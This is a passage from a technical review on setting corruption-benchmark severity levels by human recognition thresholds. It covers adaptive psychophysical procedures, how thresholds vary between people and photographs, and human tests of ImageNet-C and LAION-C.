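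The formula applies to long series of trials at one strength. At the start of a run the best strength is unknown, and King-Smith and colleagues found that other target accuracies worked somewhat better in runs of up to 16 trials.

### Assuming a slope that is too steep

Testing at 32% correct to find the 75% threshold is reliable only if the assumed slope is right, because the program extrapolates from one accuracy to the other. Watson and Pelli assumed β = 3.5, a typical value for detecting faint patterns. This is still the default in *jsQUEST*, a JavaScript version of QUEST for online experiments. The invented observer's slope for naming objects, however, is 2.

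Suppose the program tests at the strength where it expects 32% correct answers. After many trials it settles at c = 0.507, where the observer really does get 32% right. It then calculates the 75% threshold from the assumed slope:

T = 0.507 × (0.2886/1.27)^(1/β).

This gives the true value, 0.242, with β = 2, but 0.332 with β = 3.5, which is 37% too high. Collecting more data doesn't correct the error. At a noise strength of 0.332, the observer names only 59% of the photographs correctly. On ImageNet-C's scale, the error would move the threshold from between levels 3 and 4 to between levels 4 and 5.

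The bias largely disappears in long runs if the program tests at its current estimate of the 75% threshold, because the trials then cluster around the strength where accuracy really is 75%. This takes 2.3 times as many trials as testing at the most informative strength, but it seems worthwhile for naming photographs, where β is uncertain.

Short runs can still give biased thresholds. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* (Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues, 2020) simulated 30-trial runs of a ZEST-like procedure that aimed for 75% correct. Assuming too steep a psychometric curve made the estimates too high with two response choices and too low with four. The direction of the bias also depends on the target accuracy, so a benchmark maker can't apply a standard correction and would have to simulate the planned task.

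Assuming too steep a slope also makes the results look more precise than they are. King-Smith and colleagues simulated a yes/no task with a true β of 1.75 and an assumed β of 3.5. Accuracy fell only modestly, with 20 trials at the wrong slope about as good as 17 at the right one. But after eight trials the program calculated a typical error of 0.116 log units when the real one was 0.164. A program that stops once its calculated error is small enough would therefore stop too early.

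Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues tested depth perception in 260 people, many of them children, to find out which slope to assume. They describe slope by the spread, the range of strengths that contains 95% of the change in performance. Spreads varied from 0.03 to 3.5 log units, so no single assumed slope can suit everyone. They recommend choosing a value between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the spreads in the population, which gives a curve somewhat shallower than most people's. In their simulations, assuming too shallow a curve generally did less harm than assuming one that was too steep, though a severe error in either direction was harmful.

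For the invented observer, a 12-fold increase in noise produces 95% of the fall in accuracy. With β = 3.5, a 4-fold increase would be enough. Someone calibrating a benchmark should therefore measure slopes in a small pilot with photographs, or at least assume a lower β than the software's default.

The other default settings don't suit naming either. *jsQUEST* assumes a rising curve, with a guess rate of 50%, a lapse setting of 1% and a threshold at 82% correct. An experimenter who counts errors instead of correct answers, as the first section suggested, must swap the guess and lapse rates and, for the 75% threshold, set the criterion to 25% errors. The documentation also advises updating the probabilities with the strength actually shown, even if QUEST suggested another, which makes whole-number settings such as JPEG quality easy to handle.

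### Estimating the slope as well

The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler introduced in 1999, estimates the slope along with the threshold. The list of candidates now contains pairs of values, such as a threshold of 0.20 with a β of 2, and each answer changes the probability of every pair. To choose the next strength, the program tries to reduce the entropy of this distribution, a measure of uncertainty:

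H = −Σ P ln P,

where P is the probability of each candidate. H is 0 when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2008), in *A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics*, explain that the program looks one trial ahead, as in the minimum-variance method, but picks the strength with the lowest expected entropy instead of the lowest expected variance.

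The same rule can be applied to the five thresholds in the QUEST example, where the slope is fixed. After two answers, their entropy is 1.38. A third trial at the peak, 0.14, would reduce it to 1.35 on average, while a trial at 0.28 would reduce it to 1.30, the lowest value for any of the five strengths. The expected reduction is more than twice as large at 0.28, even though the program assigns a low probability to a threshold there. The predicted rate of correct answers at that strength is 42%, so the outcome is hard to predict and therefore informative.

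Estimating the slope about as accurately as the threshold takes around 500 trials rather than 30, according to *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain*, which presents a faster relative of the psi method. A program that reduces uncertainty about both will therefore waste some trials on the slope if the experimenter wants only the threshold.

Prins's psi-marginal method (2013) avoids this. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* explains that the experimenter can declare any parameter a nuisance, which the program then estimates only to the extent that doing so helps it estimate the others. Before calculating the entropy, the program adds up the probabilities of all threshold-slope pairs that share the same threshold. The slope can still vary, but the program runs no trials just to estimate it, which suits a benchmark that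 needs one threshold per corruption. A benchmark that also compares how abruptly accuracy falls under noise and blur would have to estimate the slope, β, for its own sake, which takes more trials.

### Corruptions with several parameters

*QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) generalised the approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, curve parameters and possible responses. An experimenter could, for example, vary noise and blur together and estimate how much of one people tolerate at each level of the other. Observers could also rate a photograph as clean, slightly damaged or badly damaged, instead of only giving answers scored as correct or incorrect. The designs Watson lists include measurements of noise masking, contrast sensitivity and lapse rates.

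The list of candidates quickly becomes too long as parameters are added. With 20 possible values per parameter, two parameters give 400 combinations and four give 160,000. Seven, the number of settings in ImageNet-C's snow program, would give 1.28 billion, and the Bayesian procedure has to go through the whole list for every strength it considers. *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions* puts the practical limit of QUEST+ at about four dimensions and proposes tracking a random sample of candidates instead. DiMattina (2015), in *Fast adaptive estimation of multidimensional psychometric functions*, analyses three faster versions of the psi method, because the standard one becomes unmanageable with many dimensions.

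A coarse grid can make it practical to use QUEST+ with more parameters. In *The relative contribution of color and material in object selection*, QUEST+ chose pairs of stimuli using a model with seven parameters. Seven parameters with five values each make only 78,125 combinations, though the true values may then lie between grid points. The experimenters planned for 12 observers and blocks of 270 trials. QUEST+ would choose the stimuli in eight of every nine sub-blocks, and the computer would draw them at random in the ninth.

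All these methods still need a formula for how accuracy depends on the stimulus, and nobody has one for snow. Gaussian-process methods replace the formula with the weaker assumption that similar settings lead to similar accuracy, and that this similarity fades as the settings become more different. The program uses the answers so far to estimate accuracy for every combination of settings, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. To find a threshold, it looks for a level set, which here is the boundary between settings where people name more than 75% of photographs correctly and settings where they name fewer. It chooses trials that should reveal the most about where this boundary is.

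For snow, this would remove the need to choose a path through the seven settings before testing anyone. It would produce a surface of setting combinations that are equally hard for people, and the benchmark maker would still have to pick some of them. Because the program assumes so little, it would also need more answers than a procedure with a suitable formula.

In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) mention two procedures of this kind, one by Owen and colleagues (2021) for stimuli with several dimensions and one by Keeley and colleagues (2023) that combines a Gaussian process with a partial formula. They consider both complementary to their own subject, which is finding one threshold in few trials.

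### Tests with real observers

Most evidence for Bayesian procedures comes from simulated observers, which usually follow the assumed curve and are unaffected by boredom. King-Smith and colleagues checked their simulations against 967 pairs of repeated measurements on people, who judged colours in eight-trial runs of ZEST. The differences within pairs gave an actual typical error of 0.112 log units, compared with the 0.098 that the program had calculated. Agreement was good for medium thresholds but worse for high ones. The researchers suspect that people with impaired vision had shallower curves or thresholds that changed during the run.

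*Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations in visual discrimination* (Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye, 2022) compared QUEST+ with constant stimuli and staircases in 72 adults. Each person did one of three tasks: comparing the sizes of two disks, comparing the tilts of two striped patterns at the edge of vision, or judging which of two patterns appeared first. Everyone went through all three procedures, in varying order. QUEST+ stopped after 64 trials, constant stimuli took 180 to 184, and the staircases averaged between 76 and 115, depending on the task.

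For each person, they estimated the midpoint of the curve (for instance, the size at which a disk looks as large as the reference disk) and the just-noticeable difference, which is smaller when the curve is steeper. The table gives the correlations across people between the QUEST+ and constant-stimuli estimates.

| Task | Midpoint | Just-noticeable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 0.85 | 0.75 |
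| Tilt | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Order of appearance | 0.25 | 0.40 |

For size and tilt, QUEST+ gave nearly the same average midpoints as constant stimuli with about a third of the trials. But its just-noticeable differences were 22% smaller for size and 28% smaller for tilt, so people appeared more sensitive in the 64 QUEST+ trials than in the longer procedure. In the hardest task, the correlations between QUEST+ and constant stimuli were too weak to be statistically significant with 21 people.

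Paire and colleagues also excluded nine people from the first two tasks, at least partly because QUEST+ had estimated their slopes at the shallowest value allowed. A benchmark maker should set wide limits for the slope β, especially in a task as varied as naming photographs.

The good agreement on midpoints may not extend to naming. In a "larger or smaller" task, a lapse can produce either answer, so lapses flatten the curve at both ends and hardly move the middle. In naming, lapses only produce errors, which lower the estimate of how much noise people tolerate. Similarly, growing fatigue can raise threshold estimates in a long detection experiment but leave midpoints unchanged.

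Fluctuating attention is a particular problem in online experiments. *How Does Inattention Influence the Robustness and Efficiency of Adaptive Procedures* uses simulated listeners to examine this problem in smartphone hearing tests. QUEST+ performed well with a steady rate of lapses, which it can estimate as part of the curve. When attention failed for short periods, its threshold estimates varied much more, and the study recommends the competing procedure GRaBr for unsupervised tests.

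### Which procedure is best?

Chopin and colleagues compared six procedures on simulated observers in a two-choice task with 60, 90 or 120 trials. The procedures were constant stimuli, ZEST, psi, psi-marginal and two versions in which the program narrows or widens its grid as it learns.

When performance rose steadily with the signal, the median bias was below 1% for the Bayesian procedures and above 3.5% for constant stimuli. With 120 trials, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli. But the nine constant strengths had to cover a 3,000-fold range, because Chopin and colleagues wanted a test for both healthy and impaired depth vision. The fit also used a fixed lapse rate. For most image corruptions, a pilot experiment would narrow the range, so constant stimuli should do considerably better.

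The results for curves that rise and then fall are more relevant to ImageNet-C's snow, which may not get steadily harder from one level to the next. When the programs assumed a steady rise, every procedure failed, with median biases above 4,000%. Allowing for the later fall brought the bias below 5% for all of them. Psi-marginal and its variant with an adjustable grid were again the most precise, and with 120 trials, allowing for a fall did not worsen their estimates when the curve rose steadily. Snow could cause other problems, but a benchmark maker should at least check a corruption for reversals before starting any of these procedures.

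Chopin and colleagues recommend these two procedures, but in 2020 Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues had found that ZEST with a well-chosen slope was generally less biased and more precise than versions of psi and psi-marginal. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues took the slopes, thresholds and lapse rates of their simulated observers from real people and chose ZEST's slope to suit that population, whereas Chopin and colleagues drew slopes at random from a wide range. Psi-marginal is probably the safer choice for experiments in which people name photographs, because nobody has yet established a typical slope for each corruption.

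They also simulated people who answer at random, as some online participants do. With programs that allowed for a later fall in performance, constant stimuli produced a measurable threshold for more than half of these simulated people, and psi for more than a fifth. Psi-marginal and ZEST did so for about 4% after 60 trials and about 0.15% after 120.

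## How thresholds vary between photographs and between people

The procedures described so far estimate a single threshold. In object naming, though, each combination of person and photograph has its own threshold, because some photographs remain recognizable in noise that makes others unrecognizable, and some people can name the object in a photograph when others can't. A severity level can only correspond to an average of these thresholds, and the noise strength depends on which average is used.

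### Each photograph works only once

An observer can judge the same faint pattern hundreds of times, but a photograph becomes easier to name once seen. Martens, Wahl and colleagues (2012), in *Implicit and Explicit Contributions to Object Recognition*, turned greyscale photographs of everyday objects into pure black and white, leaving blotches that were hard to recognise. People named 13% of these pictures at first sight and 53% after seeing the originals. The pictures were meant to be meaningless at first and recognisable afterwards, so the effect is probably smaller for randomly chosen photographs with noise.

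In *Visual Exploration and Object Recognition by Lattice Deformation*, Moca, Ţincaş and colleagues (2011) measured how already knowing an object affects thresholds. They drew 50 objects by distorting a regular grid of dots, at seven levels from invisible to obvious, and tested 26 people. Some people saw the levels in rising order of visibility, while others saw them in falling order and so knew the objects before they became hard to see. People who knew an object needed less visibility both to name it and to notice that it was there. The size of the effect differed from object to object, so an experimenter can't reuse photographs and correct every threshold by the same amount.

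Starting with a heavily corrupted picture and clearing it up until the observer can name it would give a complete threshold from one photograph. However, this method would probably make people look less tolerant of blur than they are, because they seem to hold on to their early guesses. *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception* describes an experiment by Bruner and Potter in which seeing a very blurry picture made it harder to recognise when it became sharper.

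A staircase or QUEST run therefore never tests the same photograph twice, so it measures a threshold for a set of photographs. To apply that threshold to a benchmark, the experimenter should draw the test photographs at random from that benchmark.

### Minimum viewing time

Even uncorrupted photographs differ widely in how hard they are to recognize. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured this difficulty as minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which at least half the viewers correctly name the object. They took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, and cropped each one around the object. Online participants saw a photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and chose the object's name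 from 50 options.

Removing faulty images left 4,771 photographs and 200,382 answers. Seven people saw each photograph at each exposure, and nobody was supposed to see the same photograph twice. Some photographs needed an exposure of only 17 milliseconds, while others needed more than a quarter of a second. The hard photographs tended to show atypical objects, difficult lighting or partly hidden things. They were also rare. Mayo and colleagues estimate that slightly under 90% of current benchmark performance comes from images that are easy for people.

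With only seven answers per exposure, the estimated viewing time for each photograph is rough. If 70% of people could name a picture at some exposure, there would still be a 13% chance that fewer than four out of seven did. But luck doesn't fully explain the differences between photographs, because 12 people in a laboratory test showed the same trend across easy and hard images. A photograph that takes longer to recognize when clean probably also becomes unrecognizable with less noise, though the experiment didn't add noise.

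Difficulty is also hard to predict without testing people. Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between minimum viewing time and an existing set of human annotations of features such as pose and lighting. Three measures taken from a neural network did somewhat better, together sorting photographs into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy. That is above chance but far too low to replace an experiment.

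### Pooling flattens the curve

Differences between photographs change the shape of the psychometric function. To see how, suppose that one person's accuracy on one photograph follows a normal curve on a logarithmic axis. Leaving out guesses and lapses,

p = Φ((t − x)/s),

where x is log₁₀ of the corruption strength and t is the value of x at which this person would name this photograph half the time. The spread s determines how gradually accuracy falls. Let s be 0.10, and let t vary normally, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between photographs and 0.12 between people. (These values are invented. A difference of 0.10 on this scale is a factor of 1.26 in strength, 0.12 is a factor of 1.32 and 0.20 is a factor of 1.58.)

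Averaging over all photographs and people gives another normal curve with the same centre. The variances of independent normal quantities add up, so its spread is

√(0.10² + 0.20² + 0.12²) = √0.0644 = 0.254.

The pooled curve and the curve for a typical person and photograph have the same 50% threshold, but the pooled 75% threshold is lower by a factor of 1.27. Accuracy on a normal curve reaches 75% at 0.674 standard deviations below the centre, which is 0.067 log units for the typical person and photograph and 0.171 for the pooled curve. The difference is 0.104 log units, and 10^0.104 is 1.27.

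The next table puts the centre of all the curves at the invented observer's 50% threshold, 0.387.

| Accuracy | Typical person, typical photograph | Typical person, many photographs | Many people, many photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.288 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| 75% | 0.331 | 0.273 | 0.261 |
| 50% | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| 25% | 0.452 | 0.548 | 0.574 |

With these spreads, most of the flattening comes from the photographs, and adding many people changes little. The gap also depends on the criterion. It is a factor of 1.57 at 90%, and at 25% the pooled threshold is the higher one. (With 16 names to guess from, the curves cross at an observed accuracy of 53% instead of 50%.)

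Pooling may also explain why slopes would be shallower for naming than for detecting faint patterns. A Weibull curve as wide as the single-photograph curve has a β of about 5.6, while one as wide as the curve for one person and many photographs has a β of about 2.5. An experimenter using QUEST should assume the shallower slope, because every trial shows a new picture.

The pooled threshold is the right one for a benchmark that applies the same noise to every photograph, because it predicts how many of the photographs people will name, but it is a poor guide to any particular photograph. At the pooled 75% threshold of 0.261, people would name the object more than 90% of the time in 57% of person-photograph pairs, and less than 10% of the time in another 10%. A severity level set at this strength would therefore consist mostly of easy photographs, along with some that are nearly impossible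 to name.

### Why people differ

Eyesight is the obvious reason thresholds differ between people. Uncorrected short sight already blurs a picture, so it should lower a person's threshold for added blur. Mayo and colleagues accepted only people with normal or corrected vision, which is sensible but limits the population their results apply to.

Thresholds also depend on how familiar people are with the categories. Mayo and colleagues used household objects that everyone was likely to know, and had participants read the list of names first. If the invented observer didn't know one of the 16 categories and always got it wrong, they would have to name 80% of the photographs in the other 15 categories to score 75% overall. This would lower the 75% threshold from 0.242 to 0.210. Practice can also change the threshold during the experiment, which Kuss and colleagues consider more of a concern with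 inexperienced observers than with trained ones.

Effort is a particular concern online. In *Large-scale crowdsourced subjective assessment of picturewise just noticeable difference* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), online workers moved a slider until they could just see the damage from image compression. Only 371 of 503 workers passed the entry quiz, and those who failed had spent less time on it and moved the slider less.

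In Mayo and colleagues' comparison of home and laboratory testing, people in the laboratory who had 10 seconds to look were nearly 100% correct, about 10% better than those at home. The researchers attribute this difference to distraction. If the invented observer's lapse rate rose from 0.02 to 0.10, the 75% threshold would fall from 0.242 to 0.200 without any change in eyesight. When the picture was shown for 17 milliseconds, however, people in the laboratory were only half as accurate as those at home, probably because some home screens were slow and showed the picture for nearly twice as long as intended.

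People in the same home may also make similar judgements. In *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?*, Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in 10 homes rate compressed videos. Two people who shared a home were generally similar in how strictly and consistently they rated, but people with the same television model in different homes were not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that viewing conditions matter more than the type of screen, although couples may also have similar habits. Either way, two people from one household provide less information about the population than two from different households.

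Experimenters who remove careless participants should avoid removing unusual ones too. Lin and colleagues discarded a worker's set of answers only if the answers were far from the consensus and not consistently on one side of it. This kept people with "golden eyes", who reliably see damage that others miss.

### Whose threshold should count?

A benchmark maker who has measured many people's thresholds still has to combine them. Suppose a population's log thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.12, the invented observer is exactly in the middle, and everyone has the same slope, lapse rate and chance rate. The 75% naming threshold can then be any of the following.

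| Summary of the population | Noise strength |
| --- | --- |
| Mean of the individual thresholds | 0.251 |
| Median of the individual thresholds | 0.242 |
| Strength at which average accuracy is 75% | 0.230 |
| Strength that 75% of people tolerate | 0.201 |
| Strength that 90% of people tolerate | 0.170 |

A person tolerates a corruption strength if they can still name at least 75% of the photographs. The mean threshold is above the median because a few very tolerant people raise it. The third row describes the "mean observer", whose accuracy at each strength is the average of everyone's. At the median threshold of 0.242, this average is only 73%, because people with lower thresholds fall further below 75% on average than people with higher thresholds rise above it.

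The first three summaries differ by less than 10%, so choosing among them matters much less than choosing the accuracy level. Requiring that 90% of people tolerate the noise has a larger effect, lowering the threshold from between ImageNet-C's levels 3 and 4 to just below level 3. This stricter threshold suits a claim such as "nearly everyone can still recognise these pictures", while the median suits a comparison with a typical person.

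The best observer could also serve as the standard. Human tests for LAION-C, a newer corruption benchmark, showed a gap between the best and the average observer. However, the best threshold in a group depends on the group's size. In the invented population, it would average about 0.33 in groups of five and 0.45 in groups of 50.

### The satisfied user ratio

Researchers in image and video compression have long set limits by the share of people who tolerate the damage. They call this share the satisfied user ratio (SUR). If F(c) is the proportion of people whose threshold is at or below the strength c, then

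SUR(c) = 1 − F(c).

In compression, the thresholds are detection thresholds, and a viewer is satisfied if the compressed version looks the same as the original. *SUR-FeatNet* (2020) defines the p% SUR as the highest distortion level at which at least p% of viewers are still satisfied. A streaming company could use the 75% SUR, a common choice, to find how far it can compress a film before more than a quarter of viewers notice. The same formula works for recognition thresholds, and the last two rows of the table above are the 75% and 90% SUR of the invented population.

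To calculate the satisfied user ratio, researchers usually fit a distribution to the individual thresholds. *Prediction of Satisfied User Ratio for Compressed Video* (2017) uses a normal distribution. Lin and colleagues fitted 18 distributions to the thresholds for 1,008 images. A statistical test rejected the normal distribution for only 20 images, so it is a reasonable choice, although the test rejected a more flexible distribution for only three.

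Zhu and colleagues checked the 75% point with ratings from 5 (imperceptible damage) to 1 (very annoying). If three quarters of viewers see nothing and give a 5 while the rest give a 4, the average should be 4.75. They measured 4.79 after adjusting the scale so that the originals scored 5. But ratings of the original and the 75% point differed significantly for only 11% of the videos. A rating study with 20 people is therefore a poor way to find the point where damage becomes visible.

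Measurement error can distort the satisfied user ratio even when the thresholds are right on average, because random errors make people's thresholds look more varied than they are. In the constant-stimuli example, 300 trials gave the invented observer's threshold a standard error of about 0.04 log units. With 30 trials it would be about 0.13, and the measured thresholds would have a spread of √(0.12² + 0.13²) = 0.18 instead of 0.12. The estimated strength that 90% of people tolerate would fall from 0.170 to about 0.14.

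### One observer made up of many people

In *Crowdsourced Estimation of Collective Just Noticeable Difference for Compressed Video*, Jenadeleh, Hamzaoui and colleagues (2024) treat the whole population as one "collective observer" instead of measuring each person's threshold. A randomly chosen person makes each comparison between an original and a compressed video, and QUEST+ uses the answers so far to choose the compressed version. The resulting curve directly gives the probability that a viewer notices the damage. The usual method finds each person's threshold with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, and then fits a distribution to the results. Jenadeleh and colleagues show that this method typically overestimates or underestimates the satisfied user ratio.

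In their simulations, the collective method gave more accurate ratios with fewer comparisons than the usual methods. The researchers then used it online to measure thresholds for 45 videos under two compression standards. They found that people were more sensitive, on average, when the original and compressed versions alternated, which made any damage flicker. The satisfied user ratio and the collective threshold therefore depend on how the experimenter presents the pictures, as individual thresholds do.

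The collective observer seems even better suited to naming objects, because each person can name the object in a photograph only once, so the photograph's threshold has to come from many people. A benchmark maker could run a separate QUEST+ session for each photograph, showing it to each new person at a strength chosen from the earlier people's answers. With the invented spreads, the curve for one photograph would have a spread of √(0.10² + 0.12²) = 0.156. At best, 42 answers, as many as Mayo and colleagues collected per photograph, would give its 50% threshold with a standard error of about 7%.

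The collective curve doesn't show how people differ. If 75% of answers are correct at some corruption strength, everyone may have a 75% chance of naming the picture, or three quarters of people may always name it and the rest never. The difference hardly matters to a streaming company choosing a compression level, but a benchmark maker who wants a level that 90% of people tolerate needs to distinguish the two cases.

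### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model separates them by estimating the individuals and the population together. For naming photographs, it could describe the log threshold of person j for photograph i as

log₁₀ T_ij = μ + a_i + b_j.

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is how much easier or harder the photograph is than average, and b_j is how much more or less tolerant the person is than average. The model assumes that the a values and the b values each follow a normal distribution, and estimates the two spreads from the data. This works even though nobody sees a photograph twice, because each person names many photographs and many people name each photograph. *A JND-based Video Quality Assessment Model and Its Application* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) takes a similar approach to compressed video, estimating the differences between people and between videos together by maximum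 likelihood.

The model also improves the estimates for individuals. Suppose one person's 30 answers suggest a threshold of 0.40 in a population with a median of 0.242. The person may be unusually tolerant or may just have been lucky. If μ and the spreads are known, the best estimate moves part of the way from the median to the person's own result on the log scale, and the fraction is

w = τ²/(τ² + e²).

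τ is the spread between people and e is the standard error of the person's own result. With τ = 0.12 and e = 0.13, w is 0.46 and the estimate becomes about 0.30. With 300 answers instead of 30, e falls to 0.04, w rises to 0.90 and the estimate is 0.38. Someone with plenty of data thus keeps nearly their own threshold, while someone with little data gets one closer to the group's.

Hierarchical fitting also improves estimates of lapse rates. According to Palamedes Toolbox, a hierarchical fit uses the other observers' lapse rates to inform each person's estimate. This helps because a single person seldom makes enough errors on easy pictures to estimate the rate precisely. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psychometric Function Fitting, Maximum-Likelihood Criterion* describes how the software automatically fits such a model when the data come from several people, and estimates the mean and standard deviation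 of the parameters across observers.

In an example from Prins (2024) in the Palamedes Toolbox's *Model Matrices*, five observers each take a test under two conditions to see whether the condition shifts the threshold. A benchmark maker could use noise and blur as the two conditions and estimate the average difference in threshold and how much that difference varies from person to person. Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions*, add that informative prior knowledge can reduce the uncertainty further. That could help when a new group does a task that an earlier group has done.

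The formula above has no term for one person's knowledge of what a particular photograph shows. Someone who keeps parrots may recognise a parrot in a noisy photograph when others can't, but each person names each photograph only once, so we can't tell this from a lucky answer. The spread of 0.10 for one person and one photograph therefore can't be observed directly and depends on the model's assumptions.

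### More trials or more people?

A hierarchical model can't make up for a sample with too few people. If J people each name n photographs, and nobody reuses anyone else's photographs, the estimated average log threshold has a variance of about

τ²/J + v/(Jn),

where v is the variance that a single answer would contribute, about 0.51 for the invented observer in the constant-stimuli experiment. Showing everyone more photographs reduces only the second term. The first term depends on how many people take part.

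| People | Photographs per person | Total answers | Standard error of the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 | 14% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 13% |
| 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 6% |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | 4% |

Collecting ten times as many answers from the same five people improves the result by only one percentage point, while spreading the original 1,500 answers over 50 people more than halves the error. The last row is a collective observer with one answer per person. This design is slightly more precise, but it gives no information about individuals, and each new participant needs instructions and some practice.

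Estimating how much people differ takes an even larger group. Even if the experimenter knows each person's threshold perfectly, the estimated spread τ has a standard error of about 35% with five people and 10% with 50. Geirhos and colleagues tested five or six observers per experiment, which is therefore too few to find the noise level that 90% of people tolerate.

The number of people needed also depends on whether thresholds vary mainly between people or between photographs. In the invented example, photographs account for 74% of the variance in thresholds. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller share for detecting JPEG damage, with differences between images explaining about 20% of the variance in their online data and 34% in an earlier laboratory study. The rest came from differences between people and from errors in setting the thresholds. Recognition may well depend more on the picture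 than detection does, but these results are a reason not to assume that people all have similar thresholds.

The pooled curve doesn't show how much of the spread comes from photographs and how much from people. If the spreads were 0.12 between photographs and 0.20 between people, instead of the other way round, the pooled spread would still be 0.254 and the pooled 75% threshold would be the same. But testing five people would then leave an error of at least 23%, however many photographs they named. Similarly, with a spread of 0.20 between photographs, an experimenter who shows everyone the same 20 photographs can't get the error for the whole benchmark below about 11%, even with thousands of participants.

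## Hand-picked levels compared with levels tied to human accuracy

With enough people and photographs, a benchmark maker could set every level of every corruption at a human threshold. None of the suites discussed here does this, but some researchers have used human answers to check hand-picked levels, choose the hardest level or renumber existing levels. Their results give a fair idea of what full calibration would change.

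### Gaps in ImageNet-C's range

Shen and colleagues measured how much of the range from an untouched photograph to a ruined one is covered by ImageNet-C. They used Hu and colleagues' measure of visual change, divided its 0-to-1 scale into narrow bins and counted a bin as covered if at least 20 images fell into it. For comparison, they made their own test sets, with 50,000 images per corruption, drawing the settings at random from each program's full range.

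| Corruption | Range covered by ImageNet-C | Range covered by random settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 38% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, so even level 1 is fairly strong on this scale. Random settings also leave some gaps. The amount of shot and impulse noise grows exponentially with the program's setting, so evenly spread settings rarely produce mild damage.

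The 7,718 participants, recruited online, saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted photographs (14 corruption types) and 50,000 on originals, or roughly 16 answers per person.

Shen and colleagues drew a smooth falling curve through the accuracies and used the area under it as the score, which is the average accuracy over the full range of visual change. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.53 for median blur, which was 0.635 times the human score, so the human score was about 0.84. None of the tested networks matched human accuracy over the full range, although the best three were more accurate than people on Gaussian noise once the visual change exceeded 0.85.

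However, this scale measures image quality rather than human accuracy. With uniform noise, people's accuracy doesn't drop noticeably until the visual change reaches about 0.8. Four fifths of the score therefore comes from pictures that people name nearly as well as clean ones, and levels set at 75% and 50% correct would probably both be in the last fifth. ImageNet-C's gap at the mild end still matters, because a classifier that fails there fails on pictures that people find easy.

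### Levels that run from easy to chance

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) used human performance to set some of its levels. The benchmark has six artificial distortions, each with five levels. One distortion covers parts of the photograph with stickers, and another rebuilds it as a mosaic of other small pictures. Li and colleagues tuned the strongest level of each distortion until either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized neural network, did no better than chance, and spaced the other levels so that accuracy would decline gradually.

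Nineteen students then completed 600 trials each in a laboratory, 11,400 in total. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had another 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. Each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions, which would mean about six students per distortion and 60 answers per student at each level.

| Distortion | Average observer | Best observer | Best model listed |
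| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glitches | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53% | 63% | 99% |
| Mosaic | 51% | 58% | 54% |
| Vertical lines | 44% | 55% | 58% |
| Geometric shapes | 34% | 40% | 81% |
| Stickers | 29% | 36% | 53% |

These figures are averages over the five levels. Across all distortions, the average observer scored 47.0% and the best observer 55.2%. The 55.2% is the mean of the six best results, so if no observer saw all the distortions, nobody achieved that score on the whole benchmark.

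The average observer's accuracy ranges from 29% to 71% across distortions, so LAION-C's levels aren't equally hard for people. This is expected, because the tuning stopped when either people or the network failed. To equalise the levels, a benchmark maker would have to weaken the stickers and strengthen the glitches. Even without that step, the human results are useful because they show that a classifier scoring 53% is well below the average person on glitches but well above the best person on stickers.

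### Renumbering levels by human difficulty

Researchers can also keep existing distortion levels and assign them new numbers based on human answers. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* for 65 combinations of distortion and strength, using answers that Geirhos and colleagues had published. They criticise both arbitrary distortion settings and dividing a model's errors by those of a reference model, as ImageNet-C does with AlexNet.

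Their score compares people's accuracy on distorted and undistorted pictures:

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u.

Here l_d is the mean of ln(a/(1 − a)) over the observers, where a is an observer's accuracy on the distorted pictures. The mean and standard deviation of the same quantity for undistorted pictures are l_u and s_u. Xu and colleagues found s_u = 0.28 and l_u = 2.14, which corresponds to about 89% correct. An accuracy of 75% then has a score of −3.7, 50% has a score of −7.6, and random guessing among 16 categories has a score of −17.3.

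The score is therefore human accuracy expressed on a different scale, so two distortions at their 75% thresholds would get about the same score, whatever their physical settings.

Xu and colleagues used clustering to sort the conditions into four groups by difficulty. The hardest group was exactly the 11 conditions in which people were not significantly above chance. Six of these used the eidolon distortion, and in one version of it people were at chance at three of the eight levels. A short human pilot could have helped place those three levels at strengths where accuracy was still falling.

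Renumbering the levels can't add ones that nobody tested. The second-hardest group was loosely defined, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the experiments had too few levels in that range. Each condition had only four observers, so the scores are rough.

### When rankings change

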